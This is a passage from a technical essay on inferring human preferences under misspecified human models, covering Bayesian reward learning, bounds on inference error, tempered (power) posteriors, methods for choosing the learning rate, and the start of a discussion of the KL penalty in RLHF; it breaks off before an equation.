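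As the theorem predicts, wrongly assuming that a person was teaching was significantly worse than failing to recognise a teacher. More surprisingly, the learner that expected people simply to act was also slightly more accurate with those who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other learner's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified.

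The teaching model predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the alternative, yet inference with it was no better. A posterior depends only on how the probability of a behaviour differs between rewards. If a model badly misjudges how often drivers stop for petrol, but by the same factor whatever they want, it predicts poorly without harming the learner's inferences. Milli and Dragan construct a case where one model gives the data four times as much probability as the other does, but leads to worse inferences. That case also relies on a wrong prior. The better-predicting model matches the data's frequencies exactly, but the even prior does not match the mix of people.

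### Comparing things with limited attention

A person who chooses between two answers from a language model may split evenly because the answers are equally good, or because the difference is hard to spot. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". In its model, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention this particular comparison receives, and η is a default, such as a liking for the first answer shown. The usual Boltzmann model for comparisons sets η to zero and uses one β for every pair.

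If attention is low but equal across pairs, and there is no default, the usual model recovers the right rewards on a smaller scale. Unequal attention is worse because it can make the model rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because the flaw that separates B from C is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the learner ranks B first. B's frequent wins over C raise its score above A's, and this would happen even with unlimited data.

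With a prior that treats the three answers alike, picking one at random yields 1 on average, the same as the learner gets by choosing B. If only A and B are available, the learner still gets 1, while picking at random yields 1.5 on average.

Labels alone can't repair the model either. The paper proves that any set of rewards fits the observed choices if the defaults can vary. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with every majority fit, given suitable levels of attention. A learner that allowed for varying defaults and attention would find that many sets of rewards fit the choices equally well, and would have to rely on its prior to choose between them.

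Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, show the predicted kind of pattern. If each model had a single score, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to those of A over C. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds did not fit this rule, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The misfit is small, and pooling different voters and prompts could also produce it. Counting ties as half-wins made the result only borderline significant.

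Response times can help separate close comparisons from hidden ones. In a task where 25 people judged the angles of bars, their choices revealed almost nothing about how large the difference was. But the participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experimenters had set the true differences, which nobody can do for answers whose value is in dispute.

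### Which way to err

A designer who has to guess should prefer the guess that keeps the learner closer to its prior. That means leaving out options the person may not have had, assuming that people act for themselves, and choosing a low β. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If a person makes a choice that is g units worse than the best available, its probability under the true reward is at most e^(−βg), so at a high β one mistake greatly lowers the likelihood of the true reward. If the person chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best fits at any β.

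Overconfidence can also do more harm than underreaction, because an overconfident learner's log loss can grow without limit, while an underreacting learner does no worse on average than its prior.

But moving less only slows the peanut learner's drift towards flashy wrapping. So a designer should first check for reversals by asking whether the people being watched might have lacked a better option than the one they chose, or failed to notice it.

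Sometimes the designer can instead bring people's behaviour closer to the model. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, training people did this, and rewording the question did so for only some models and settings. After training in one task, people did not conform to one of the models in a new task, possibly because the procedure had tired them.

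## How the size of the error matters

When a learner chooses between two roads, a large error in its human model can be harmless and a small one harmful, because the recommendation changes only when a probability crosses a threshold. When the learner estimates an amount instead, the loss grows smoothly with the error, and a short calculation gives the exact point at which the prior does better.

### A report with a constant bias

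Let θ be the number of extra minutes a driver would accept for a quiet road. Among drivers, θ averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the learner knows both figures. After a trip, the navigation app asks the driver to state her θ. Her answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 4, and they are also too high by a constant b because she thinks she is more patient than she is. The learner allows for the daily variation but assumes b is zero.

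Let μ be the prior mean, τ² the prior variance (9) and σ² the variance of the answers (16). If the distributions are normal, the learner's estimate after an answer y is

$$\hat\theta = \mu + w\,(y - \mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here w is 0.36, so the learner moves about a third of the way from the prior mean to the answer. Since y equals θ + b plus noise, the average squared error is

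$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta - \theta)^2\big] = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} + w^2 b^2$$

The first term, 5.76, is the error of a learner that knows b and corrects for it. The second is the cost of ignoring b. A learner that falls back to the prior always guesses μ, so its average squared error is τ², or 9. The prior therefore does better when w²b² exceeds τ² minus the first term, which is τ⁴/(τ² + σ²). Dividing by w² gives

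$$b^2 > \tau^2 + \sigma^2$$

The threshold is 25, so the driver can overstate her patience by up to 5 minutes before the learner would do better to ignore her. If b differs between drivers and is unrelated to θ, the same condition holds with the average of b² on the left.

Now suppose she answers n times, with the same b each time. The average of her answers has a noise variance of σ²/n, so the threshold falls to τ² + σ²/n. The prior's squared error is 9 throughout this table:

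| Overstatement | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 4 minutes | 7.8 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 16 |
| 6 minutes | 10.4 | 20.0 | 30.1 | 36 |
| Threshold for b | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

If she overstates by 4 minutes, the learner does better than the prior after one or two answers and worse from the third onwards. Averaging removes the daily variation but not b, which is the same in every answer. The learner also gives the answers more weight as they accumulate, so more of the bias gets into its estimate. (At a suitably reduced weight, even a biased answer would do no worse than the prior.)

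Log loss is less forgiving, because the learner also becomes more certain. Writing s² for σ²/n, the prior has the lower log loss when

$$b^2 > s^2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\tau^2}\right)\ln\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}\right)$$

The threshold is about 4.5 minutes for one answer and 1.6 minutes for 16. It shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows, so any constant bias, however small, eventually makes the learner's beliefs score worse than the prior. If the answers overstate by one minute, the beliefs become worse than the prior at the 58th answer. The estimate's average squared error is then 1.2, against 9 for the prior, but the learner is nearly certain of a value that is a minute too high.

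### Where the beliefs settle

Unlimited answers lead this learner to θ + b. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe the general rule. Under regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior converges to the parameter whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to the actual behaviour:

$$\theta_\infty = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid \theta)\,\|\,Q(y \mid \theta')\big)$$

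In the example, the divergence between the true distribution P and the learner's distribution Q is (θ + b − θ′)²/2σ², which is zero at θ′ = θ + b. At that value, the learner predicts the distribution of the driver's answers exactly, so checking its predictions against more of her answers would never reveal the bias. The learner's beliefs end up at θ + b whatever the prior, unless the prior rules that value out.

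The closest parameter can be right about one quantity and badly wrong about another. A learner that fits a normal distribution to non-normal data still recovers the true mean and standard deviation. But Owhadi and colleagues calculate that it can underestimate the chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million.

A learner that acts while it is learning may never settle. A navigation system's recommendations affect which trips it observes, and so which θ fits best. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend a 1966 theorem of Berk's to learners whose actions affect what they observe. Beliefs still concentrate near the parameters with the lowest KL divergence, but the divergence depends on how often the learner has taken each action, so the closest parameter can move. In some of their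 examples, the learner keeps switching between actions but the share of time it spends on each settles. In others, the shares keep changing too.

### How a tiny error can cause a large one

A constant bias of b shifts the long-run estimate by exactly b. Hong and colleagues asked whether the error in the inferred reward always stays in proportion to the error in the human model. They studied learners that pick the single best-fitting θ. They measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They didn't use the reward the learner goes on to earn, because that depends on the environment, and some environments magnify small disagreements about rewards.

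The first theorem in "On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" is a negative result for continuous actions, such as joystick movements. For any human model and any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like, in every situation and for all reward parameters θ, but for whom the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest that the range of θ allows. The observed actions are also the ones she is most likely to take, so the error can't be due to unlucky data.

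In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are better for her if θ is near 1, and low numbers if θ is near 0. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But her true θ is near 0, and when θ is near 0 she hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the learner's model. The proof puts an interval like this around every observed action.

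The construction works only because the quirk matches data the learner has already seen. If the divergence is 0.001 nats, the chance that any one of her choices falls in such an interval is close to zero under the model and at most about 2 percentage points higher in reality. Her "most likely" actions have the highest probability density, but she would rarely take them. Hong and colleagues themselves consider the scenario impractical.

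Owhadi and colleagues report a similar result for learners that compute a full posterior. With continuous outcomes, two people can start from arbitrarily close models, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Any exact set of measurements has a tiny probability under every parameter, so a change to the model too small to notice can outweigh that probability.

With a finite number of outcomes, inference is robust to small errors in the model. In one of the paper's examples, a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads, while the others land heads 49% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the trick coin is 0.93. An observer who thinks that there are 100 coins and that the others are fair would put it at 0.91. A driver choosing between two roads also has a finite number of options, so that case is more like the coins than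 the joystick.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' second theorem limits the error under a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. This has to hold for every action in every situation, both for the person's actual behaviour and for the human model. Then

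$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid s, \theta)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid s, \theta)\big)\Big]$$

where s runs over the situations the person encounters. The left side is an average over data sets, which removes the rare, misleading ones that the negative result depends on. If a better human model halves the divergence, the limit on the error halves too.

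For the driver's answers, c is 1/σ² and the divergence is b²/(2σ²), so the limit is b². With unlimited answers, the learner's squared error is exactly b², so no tighter limit of this form is possible without further assumptions.

The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to θ. In the choice between the motorway and the back road, with θ from 0 to 2, c is about 0.2 at β = 1. At β = 10 it falls to about 0.005, because drivers at either end of the range are almost certain of their choice, and a small change in θ hardly affects what they choose. The multiplier 2/c rises from 10 to about 440. The theorem's guarantee is therefore much weaker for a human model that assumes very reliable choices.

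The condition is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues expect many kinds of behaviour to satisfy this, but they describe a simple three-by-three gridworld where it fails. The value of going up there is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, so going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A step up is then evidence for both low and high values of θ, and a slight error in the human model can move the best-fitting θ from one end of the range to the other.

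They also calculate upper limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these limits are very loose. For example, with five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.98 when the true rate is 0.97, their formula allows a divergence of up to 500 nats. The experiments are a better guide to the effects of such biases.

Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three gridworlds who could head for a goal worth θ = 3 or stop early at a waypoint worth 1. She moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. She either underestimated this risk or discounted later rewards too heavily, and the learner's model included neither bias. The learner inferred the reward from the exact frequency of each action instead of a sample. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the model and her behaviour, and small divergences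 led to small errors. θ could be anything from 1 to 4, so a learner that always guessed the midpoint, 2.5, would have a squared error of 0.25. An inferred θ is more accurate than that guess only if its squared error is smaller.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning to fly. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate the pooled games of ten real players, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They then changed the learner's human model in steps from near-perfect play to the imitation policy, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model came closer to how the players flew. This is encouraging, but all these models are mixtures of the same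 two policies, so the experiment doesn't test a model that is slightly wrong in some other way.

### From the bound to a comparison with the prior

The prior mean has an average squared error equal to the prior variance, so Hong and colleagues' theorem gives a sufficient condition for inference to do better:

$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] < \tau^2$$

The average on the left now covers the values of θ in the prior as well as the situations. For the driver's answers, the condition holds when the divergence is below 0.28 nats per answer, which corresponds to an overstatement of less than 3 minutes. In other problems the bound may be loose, and inference can then beat the prior even if the condition fails.

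The theorem leaves out sampling error. Hong and colleagues take the true θ to be the value that best fits the observed data under the person's actual behaviour, so the bound limits only how far the wrong model moves the estimate. If the driver gives one answer with no bias, the divergence is zero and the condition holds. But a best-fit learner uses that answer as its estimate, which gives a squared error of 16, compared with 9 for the prior.

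A designer can allow for this by adding the two errors before squaring. Let e be the root-mean-square error of a best-fit learner with the correct human model and the same amount of data. Inference beats the prior mean if

$$e + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]} < \tau$$

With 16 answers, e is 1 minute, so any overstatement below 2 minutes is safe. The exact threshold for a best-fit learner is 2.8 minutes. To estimate the divergence, the designer needs to observe the behaviour of people whose θ she already knows, such as players she has told where to land.

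### Which human models tolerate which errors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the human model do no harm. They assume unlimited data, so the learner knows the exact probability that the human takes each action in each state. The learner then infers a reward that would produce this behaviour under its human model. By one standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. By the other, the inferred reward must also rank all other policies in the same order, which a learner needs if it may be unable to use an optimal policy.

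| Human model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the best actions remain the likeliest | Wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

The third model assumes that people trade off reward against randomness in their behaviour. A learner that assumes perfect choice treats everything a person does as optimal, so it infers a reward under which even her mistakes are optimal. The Boltzmann learner needs only that she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A driver meets this condition if her trips suit her 60% of the time, but not if they suit her 45% of the time.

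None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about what each action leads to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee similar policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give them. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they order policies identically, 1 means they order them oppositely, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

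Their explanation uses rewards that cancel out. Suppose a driver can go straight home or pass through a town, where she gains 990 on the way in and loses 1,000 on the way out, one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990, so they cancel. A learner that assumes 0.99 can't infer from her behaviour whether her reward includes these amounts. If she really discounts at 0.98, the loss counts as 980 and the town is worth an extra 10 to her, which may decide her route. Scaling up both amounts in proportion can make this difference as large as you like, even when the two rates are almost equal.

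The same paper proves that, for any human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, small errors in the assumed behaviour can also completely reverse the inferred order. Suppose the back road is better for one driver by 0.01 units and worse for another by 0.01. At β = 1, the first takes it 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point makes the learner confuse the two drivers, although they rank the roads in opposite orders. Excluding people with weak preferences overall doesn't solve this, because both roads might be worth about 100 to each driver and still differ by only 0.01.

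### Beliefs that jump

Small errors can also matter when several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, because Berk's theorem doesn't determine which of them the learner will come to believe. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, proves that the posterior settles on the explanations surrounded by the most parameter values that fit almost as well.

In Jin's main example, a worker tries to explain an unsuccessful career. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter, or she may have some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. Both explanations fit perfectly. On a chart of ability against circumstances, the first is a line and the second is a point. After t observations, the values that still fit well form a strip about 1/√t wide around the line and a disc with an area of about 1/t around the point. The odds in favour of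 the line therefore grow like √t, whatever smooth prior she started with.

According to Jin, an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation wins. As a rough calculation, suppose a flaw in the worker's model makes the point fit better than the line by 0.001 nats per observation. The data then favour the point by a factor of e^(0.001t). The odds that she has no ability rise for the first 500 observations and then fall, and after about 4,000, when this factor overtakes √t, she favours the other explanation. A learner could switch in the same way between two rewards, such as liking quiet roads and disliking tolls, if the trips it sees fit both.

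### Why the results do not conflict

Hong and colleagues call their message optimistic, while Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to inferring preferences from behaviour. Both sets of theorems are correct. Hong and colleagues bound the average error in θ for behaviour that satisfies log-concavity, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, which a single counterexample rules out.

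The papers also disagree about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Doubling a reward can take it far from the original without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and leave open how often log-concavity holds.

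These objections are fair, but the order of policies can also mislead. A learner that confuses the two drivers above gets the order of the roads backwards, yet each driver loses only 0.01 units, or about three seconds of driving. A comparison with the prior averages over rewards according to their prior probability, so a counterexample matters only in proportion to its probability and the loss it causes. Results like Hong and colleagues' are more relevant to this comparison, provided that their conditions hold.

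A prior can also rule out the counterexamples. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their negative results may not hold if the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards that includes the true one. The rewards of 990 and −1,000 are possible only because their theorem allows any reward at any step.

Suppose instead that the only unknown is q, the value of quiet in minutes, which counts at the start of the trip. As in the earlier example of the two commuters, the motorway takes 2 minutes at the first step and 18 at the second, and the back road takes 25 at the second. A driver with discount rate γ values the back road more than the motorway when q is above 7γ − 2. With unlimited trips to learn from, a Boltzmann learner that has the right β but assumes a discount rate of 0.99 therefore overestimates q by 7(0.99 − γ) minutes.

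If her true rate is 0.98, the overestimate is 0.07 minutes, negligible next to the prior's standard deviation of 3 minutes. If her rate is 0.2, like the short-sighted commuter's, the overestimate is 5.5 minutes and the prior does better. The wrong model and the prior do equally well at a rate of about 0.56.

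## Giving behaviour less weight instead of discarding it

At a discount rate of about 0.56, the wrong model and the prior each have a squared error of about 9. Averaging their two estimates reduces the squared error to 4.5, because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel. It is usually best to give behaviour some weight rather than rely on it fully or ignore it.

### The best weight for a biased answer

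The driver who overstates her patience shows how to find that point. As before, θ is the number of extra minutes she would accept for a quiet road, with a prior mean μ of 5 and a prior variance τ² of 9. Her answer y varies from day to day with a variance σ² of 16, and it is too high by b. The learner estimates θ as μ + w(y − μ), but the designer can now choose any weight w. The average squared error is

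$$(1-w)^2\,\tau^2 + w^2\,(\sigma^2 + b^2)$$

The first term is the cost of staying close to the prior, and the second is the cost of letting noise and bias into the estimate. The sum is smallest at

$$w^* = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2 + b^2}$$

An ordinary Bayesian update leaves out b² and uses a weight of 0.36 whatever the bias. The best weight treats the squared bias as extra noise. The prior's squared error is 9 in every row:

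| Overstatement | Best weight | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 minutes | 0.31 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 4 minutes | 0.22 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 6 minutes | 0.15 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 minutes | 0.07 | 8.4 | 18.7 |

The best weight is never zero, however large the bias, because more patient drivers still tend to give higher answers. For any kind of numerical report, the best weight is the covariance of θ and y divided by the average of (y − μ)², which is zero only if θ and y are uncorrelated. If the drivers who valued quiet most gave the lowest answers, the best weight would be negative, and the learner should move its estimate away from the answer. In that case, a learner that can't use a negative weight does best with a weight of zero.

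At the best weight, which replaces σ² with σ²/n for n answers, more answers no longer do harm. With an overstatement of 4 minutes, the squared error after 16 answers is 5.9, compared with 13.9 for the ordinary learner, which did worse than the prior from the third answer onwards.

To use the formula, the designer needs to know the rough size of the bias but not its direction. (If she knew both, she could subtract the bias.) Any positive weight below twice the best one beats the prior, so she always does better than the prior if she assumes a bias at least 71% as large as the true one. Assuming too large a bias only wastes information.

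### Raising the likelihood to a power

Most behaviour is not a numerical answer, so the learner needs a more general way to reduce its weight. It can raise the human model's probabilities to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$Q_\eta(\theta \mid b) = \frac{Q(b \mid \theta)^{\eta}\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} Q(b \mid \theta')^{\eta}\,P(\theta')}$$

Here b is the observed behaviour and Q is the learner's model of the human. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. Statisticians call the result a power posterior or tempered posterior, and η the learning rate.

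The overconfident learner from earlier gives "values quiet" a prior probability of 0.2 and assumes that trips are 90% reliable, when the true figure is 60%. With η = 0.5, the likelihoods of a back-road trip become √0.9 = 0.949 for a driver who values quiet and √0.1 = 0.316 for one who doesn't. The weights are 0.2 × 0.949 = 0.190 and 0.8 × 0.316 = 0.253, so the learner's probability that the driver values quiet rises to 0.43.

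| η | Probability of "values quiet" after one back-road trip | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Motorway |
| 0.18 | 0.27 | Motorway |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | Motorway |
| 1 | 0.69 | Back road |

A power of 0.18 gives exactly the correct posterior, because this learner's only mistake is to exaggerate the log-odds of every trip by a factor of 5.4. Any power below 0.63 stops a single trip from changing the recommendation.

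A power can't repair a reversed reading. If only 45% of trips suit the driver, each trip is evidence for the opposite of what the learner thinks, and every positive power moves it the wrong way. For log loss, a short calculation separates the two cases. Provided that the prior is accurate and the human model rules nothing out, some positive power beats the prior exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{P(\theta,\,b)}\big[\ln Q(b \mid \theta)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{P(\theta)\,P(b)}\big[\ln Q(b \mid \theta)\big]$$

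The left side pairs each person's behaviour with her own θ, and the right side pairs it with the θ of someone chosen at random. The human model therefore passes this test if it fits people's behaviour even slightly better with their own θ than with a stranger's. The driver at 60% passes, but the driver at 45% fails. For the shoppers who all buy the same packet of peanuts, the two sides are equal, so the learner should discard their purchases. Log loss is convex in η, so the best power is zero whenever the test fails.

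### How the power should change with more data

For the driver's numerical answers, a power of η has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by η. After n answers with the same bias, the power that produces the best weight is

$$\eta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\,b^2}$$

With an overstatement of 4 minutes, this power is 1/(1 + n). Sixteen answers then count for slightly less than one unbiased answer, and no number of answers would count for more than one. If the overstatement is 2 minutes, the limit is four unbiased answers. At this power the learner's stated variance equals its average squared error, so its log loss stays below the prior's.

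A fixed power does not give this protection. A learner that uses η = 0.5 throughout still converges on θ + 4, but needs twice as many answers to get there.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reach a power of the same form by a different route. They suppose that some process has slightly corrupted the data, so the learner should condition on the true data being *close* to what it observed instead of identical to it. If closeness means a small KL divergence, whose size has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a power posterior with

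$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

This matches the driver's formula when α = σ²/b². In Miller and Dunson's example, an experimenter tests whether a coin is fair, and corruption makes the recorded share of heads 51%. With enough tosses, the ordinary Bayesian probability that the coin is unfair approaches 1. Miller and Dunson allow for a shift of about two percentage points, which gives α = 1,250, and their posterior continues to favour a fair coin however many tosses are recorded. If the recorded share is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the posterior correctly rejects fairness. But it stays needlessly vague if the data are cleaner than expected.

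### Why lowering β is a different adjustment

Lowering the rationality parameter β also leads back to the prior, since a person with β = 0 chooses at random. In the two-road examples so far, halving β has exactly the same effect as a power of one half, because the two kinds of driver had equally strong and opposite preferences. In general, the two adjustments treat the denominator of the Boltzmann formula differently. Write Z_β(θ) for that denominator. The two likelihoods are

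$$\text{power } \eta:\ \frac{e^{\eta\beta\, r_\theta(c)}}{Z_\beta(\theta)^{\eta}} \qquad\qquad \text{lower } \beta:\ \frac{e^{\eta\beta\, r_\theta(c)}}{Z_{\eta\beta}(\theta)}$$

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out the same difference in regression between raising the likelihood to a power and increasing the noise variance.

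The difference can be large. Suppose every driver prefers the back road, half of them by 0.5 units and half by 3 units. A learner with a prior of 0.5 on the strong preference has to infer which kind of driver it is observing.

| Learner's human model | Probability of a strong preference after a back-road trip | After a motorway trip |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 0.502 | Almost 0 |
| β = 10, with a power of 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.08 |
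| β = 1 | 0.605 | 0.11 |

Both adjustments make the learner more cautious after a motorway trip, but lowering β moves it further from its prior after a back-road trip. At β = 10, both kinds of driver almost always take the back road, so the learner learns almost nothing from the trip. At β = 1, a driver with a weak preference takes the motorway 38% of the time, so choosing the back road becomes evidence of a strong preference.

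So a low β isn't always the cautious choice, because it assumes that people choose unreliably and the learner draws conclusions from that assumption. Raising the likelihood to a power below one shrinks every log-likelihood ratio by the same factor, without assuming anything about people. This suits a designer who distrusts the human model but has no better one.

### Choosing the power from data

A designer who doesn't know the size of the error can't simply treat the power η like any other unknown and estimate it from behaviour. Grünwald and van Ommen found that it doesn't work to pick the value under which the learner best predicts the data. In their simplest experiment, about half the data points lie exactly at the origin and the rest scatter around a flat line, but the model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The model can use up to 50 polynomial terms, and after 100 points ordinary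 Bayes fits a curve with spurious bends. In their main experiments, which replaced the polynomial terms with many independent inputs, this method of estimating η tended to choose values close to 1, which did not improve the predictions.

A blend of bad explanations can predict well. Suppose a learner considers two explanations of a driver's behaviour, one in which she takes the back road 20% of the time and one in which she takes it 80% of the time, but she actually takes it half the time. If the learner gives each explanation a probability of one half, its blended prediction is 50%, and its average log loss is 0.69 nats per trip, the lowest possible. Either explanation alone would average 0.92. A score for blended predictions therefore can't show that both explanations are wrong.

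Their SafeBayes method scores single explanations instead. For each candidate power, it goes through the observations in order. Before each one, it computes the power posterior from the earlier observations, and then records the average log loss of a prediction made with one θ drawn from that posterior. It chooses the power with the lowest total:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q_\eta(\cdot \mid b_1,\dots,b_{i-1})}\big[-\ln Q(b_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

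In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes set the power to about 0.4, and the spurious bends disappeared. When the model was correct, SafeBayes usually performed as well as ordinary Bayes or only slightly worse. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the approach to logistic regression, which covers Boltzmann choices between two options when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

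Wu and Martin (2020) compared SafeBayes with three other methods of choosing the power in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. One matches the information a correct model would be expected to gain, another matches the spread of resampled estimates, and the third adjusts the power until 95% credible regions contain the best-fitting parameter 95% of the time. All four worked well when the model was only slightly wrong. With more severe errors in a linear regression, only the method that adjusts for coverage kept it at 95%. The choice of method hardly affected the accuracy of the central estimate, because in these tests the power mainly changed the width of the posterior.

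McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has concentrated, all powers in a fixed positive range give almost identical predictions, even if the model is wrong. Predictive accuracy then can't identify the best power. In small samples, cross-validation often selected an extreme power, which ignores either the data or the prior.

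Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, instead choose the smallest power at which data simulated from the fitted model look like the real data. This gave promising results in a model of how word meanings change. But Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this method can't work in a standard Gaussian regression with an uninformative prior. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every power. If the variance is unknown, the result doesn't depend on the data, so the method in effect chooses the power before seeing any. It usually picks the smallest value available, which made prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as necessary.

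### Why good prediction need not mean a good reward

A more basic limitation of these methods is that they evaluate a power by how well the learner predicts behaviour, or by how well its posterior covers the parameter that predicts behaviour best. For the driver who overstates her patience, that parameter is θ + b.

Suppose a designer sets the weight on a driver's first answer by how well it helps to predict her second, averaged over many drivers who all overstate by 4 minutes. The second answer contains the same bias, so the best weight for predicting it is

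$$\frac{\tau^2 + b^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2 + b^2} = 0.61$$

The best weight for estimating θ is 0.22, and ordinary Bayes uses 0.36. The data therefore lead the designer to raise the weight when it should be lowered, and they do so more strongly as the bias grows. SafeBayes considers no power above 1, so here it would choose 1, which is ordinary Bayes. It would still choose 1 if the overstatement were 6 minutes, even though the learner would do better to ignore the answer.

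Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use separate scores for predicting new data and for estimating parameters, both computed on data held back from the learner. Their estimation score doesn't solve this problem, because its target is again the best-fitting parameter. Held-back data help only if they are free of the bias. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind by Shen and others, which uses old data from one group, such as adults in a drug trial, to help estimate the effect in another, such as children. If the two effects differ, the power on the old data tends to zero as both data sets grow. A designer could treat the driver's answers as the old data, but she would need a second, more trustworthy source of evidence about θ.

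Grünwald and van Ommen recommend SafeBayes only for tasks where the best-fitting parameter is also a good one to act on. For other tasks, they say the designer must change the model itself, for instance by building the likelihood from the loss she cares about. In a medical example from Wu and Martin, the aim was to find the smallest improvement in a measurement that patients notice. With a badly wrong logistic model, all four ways of choosing the power gave poor coverage. When they replaced the likelihood with a count of misclassified patients, the calibration method reached its 95% coverage target. But this count required the patients' own reports of whether the treatment had worked. For a reward learner, the equivalent would be evidence of what people want that doesn't depend on the suspect human model.

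### The penalty in preference training

Developers of language models use a similar dial in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a model on example answers, which gives a reference model. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 use the KL divergence as the penalty. For a policy π, which gives each answer y a probability, the objective is

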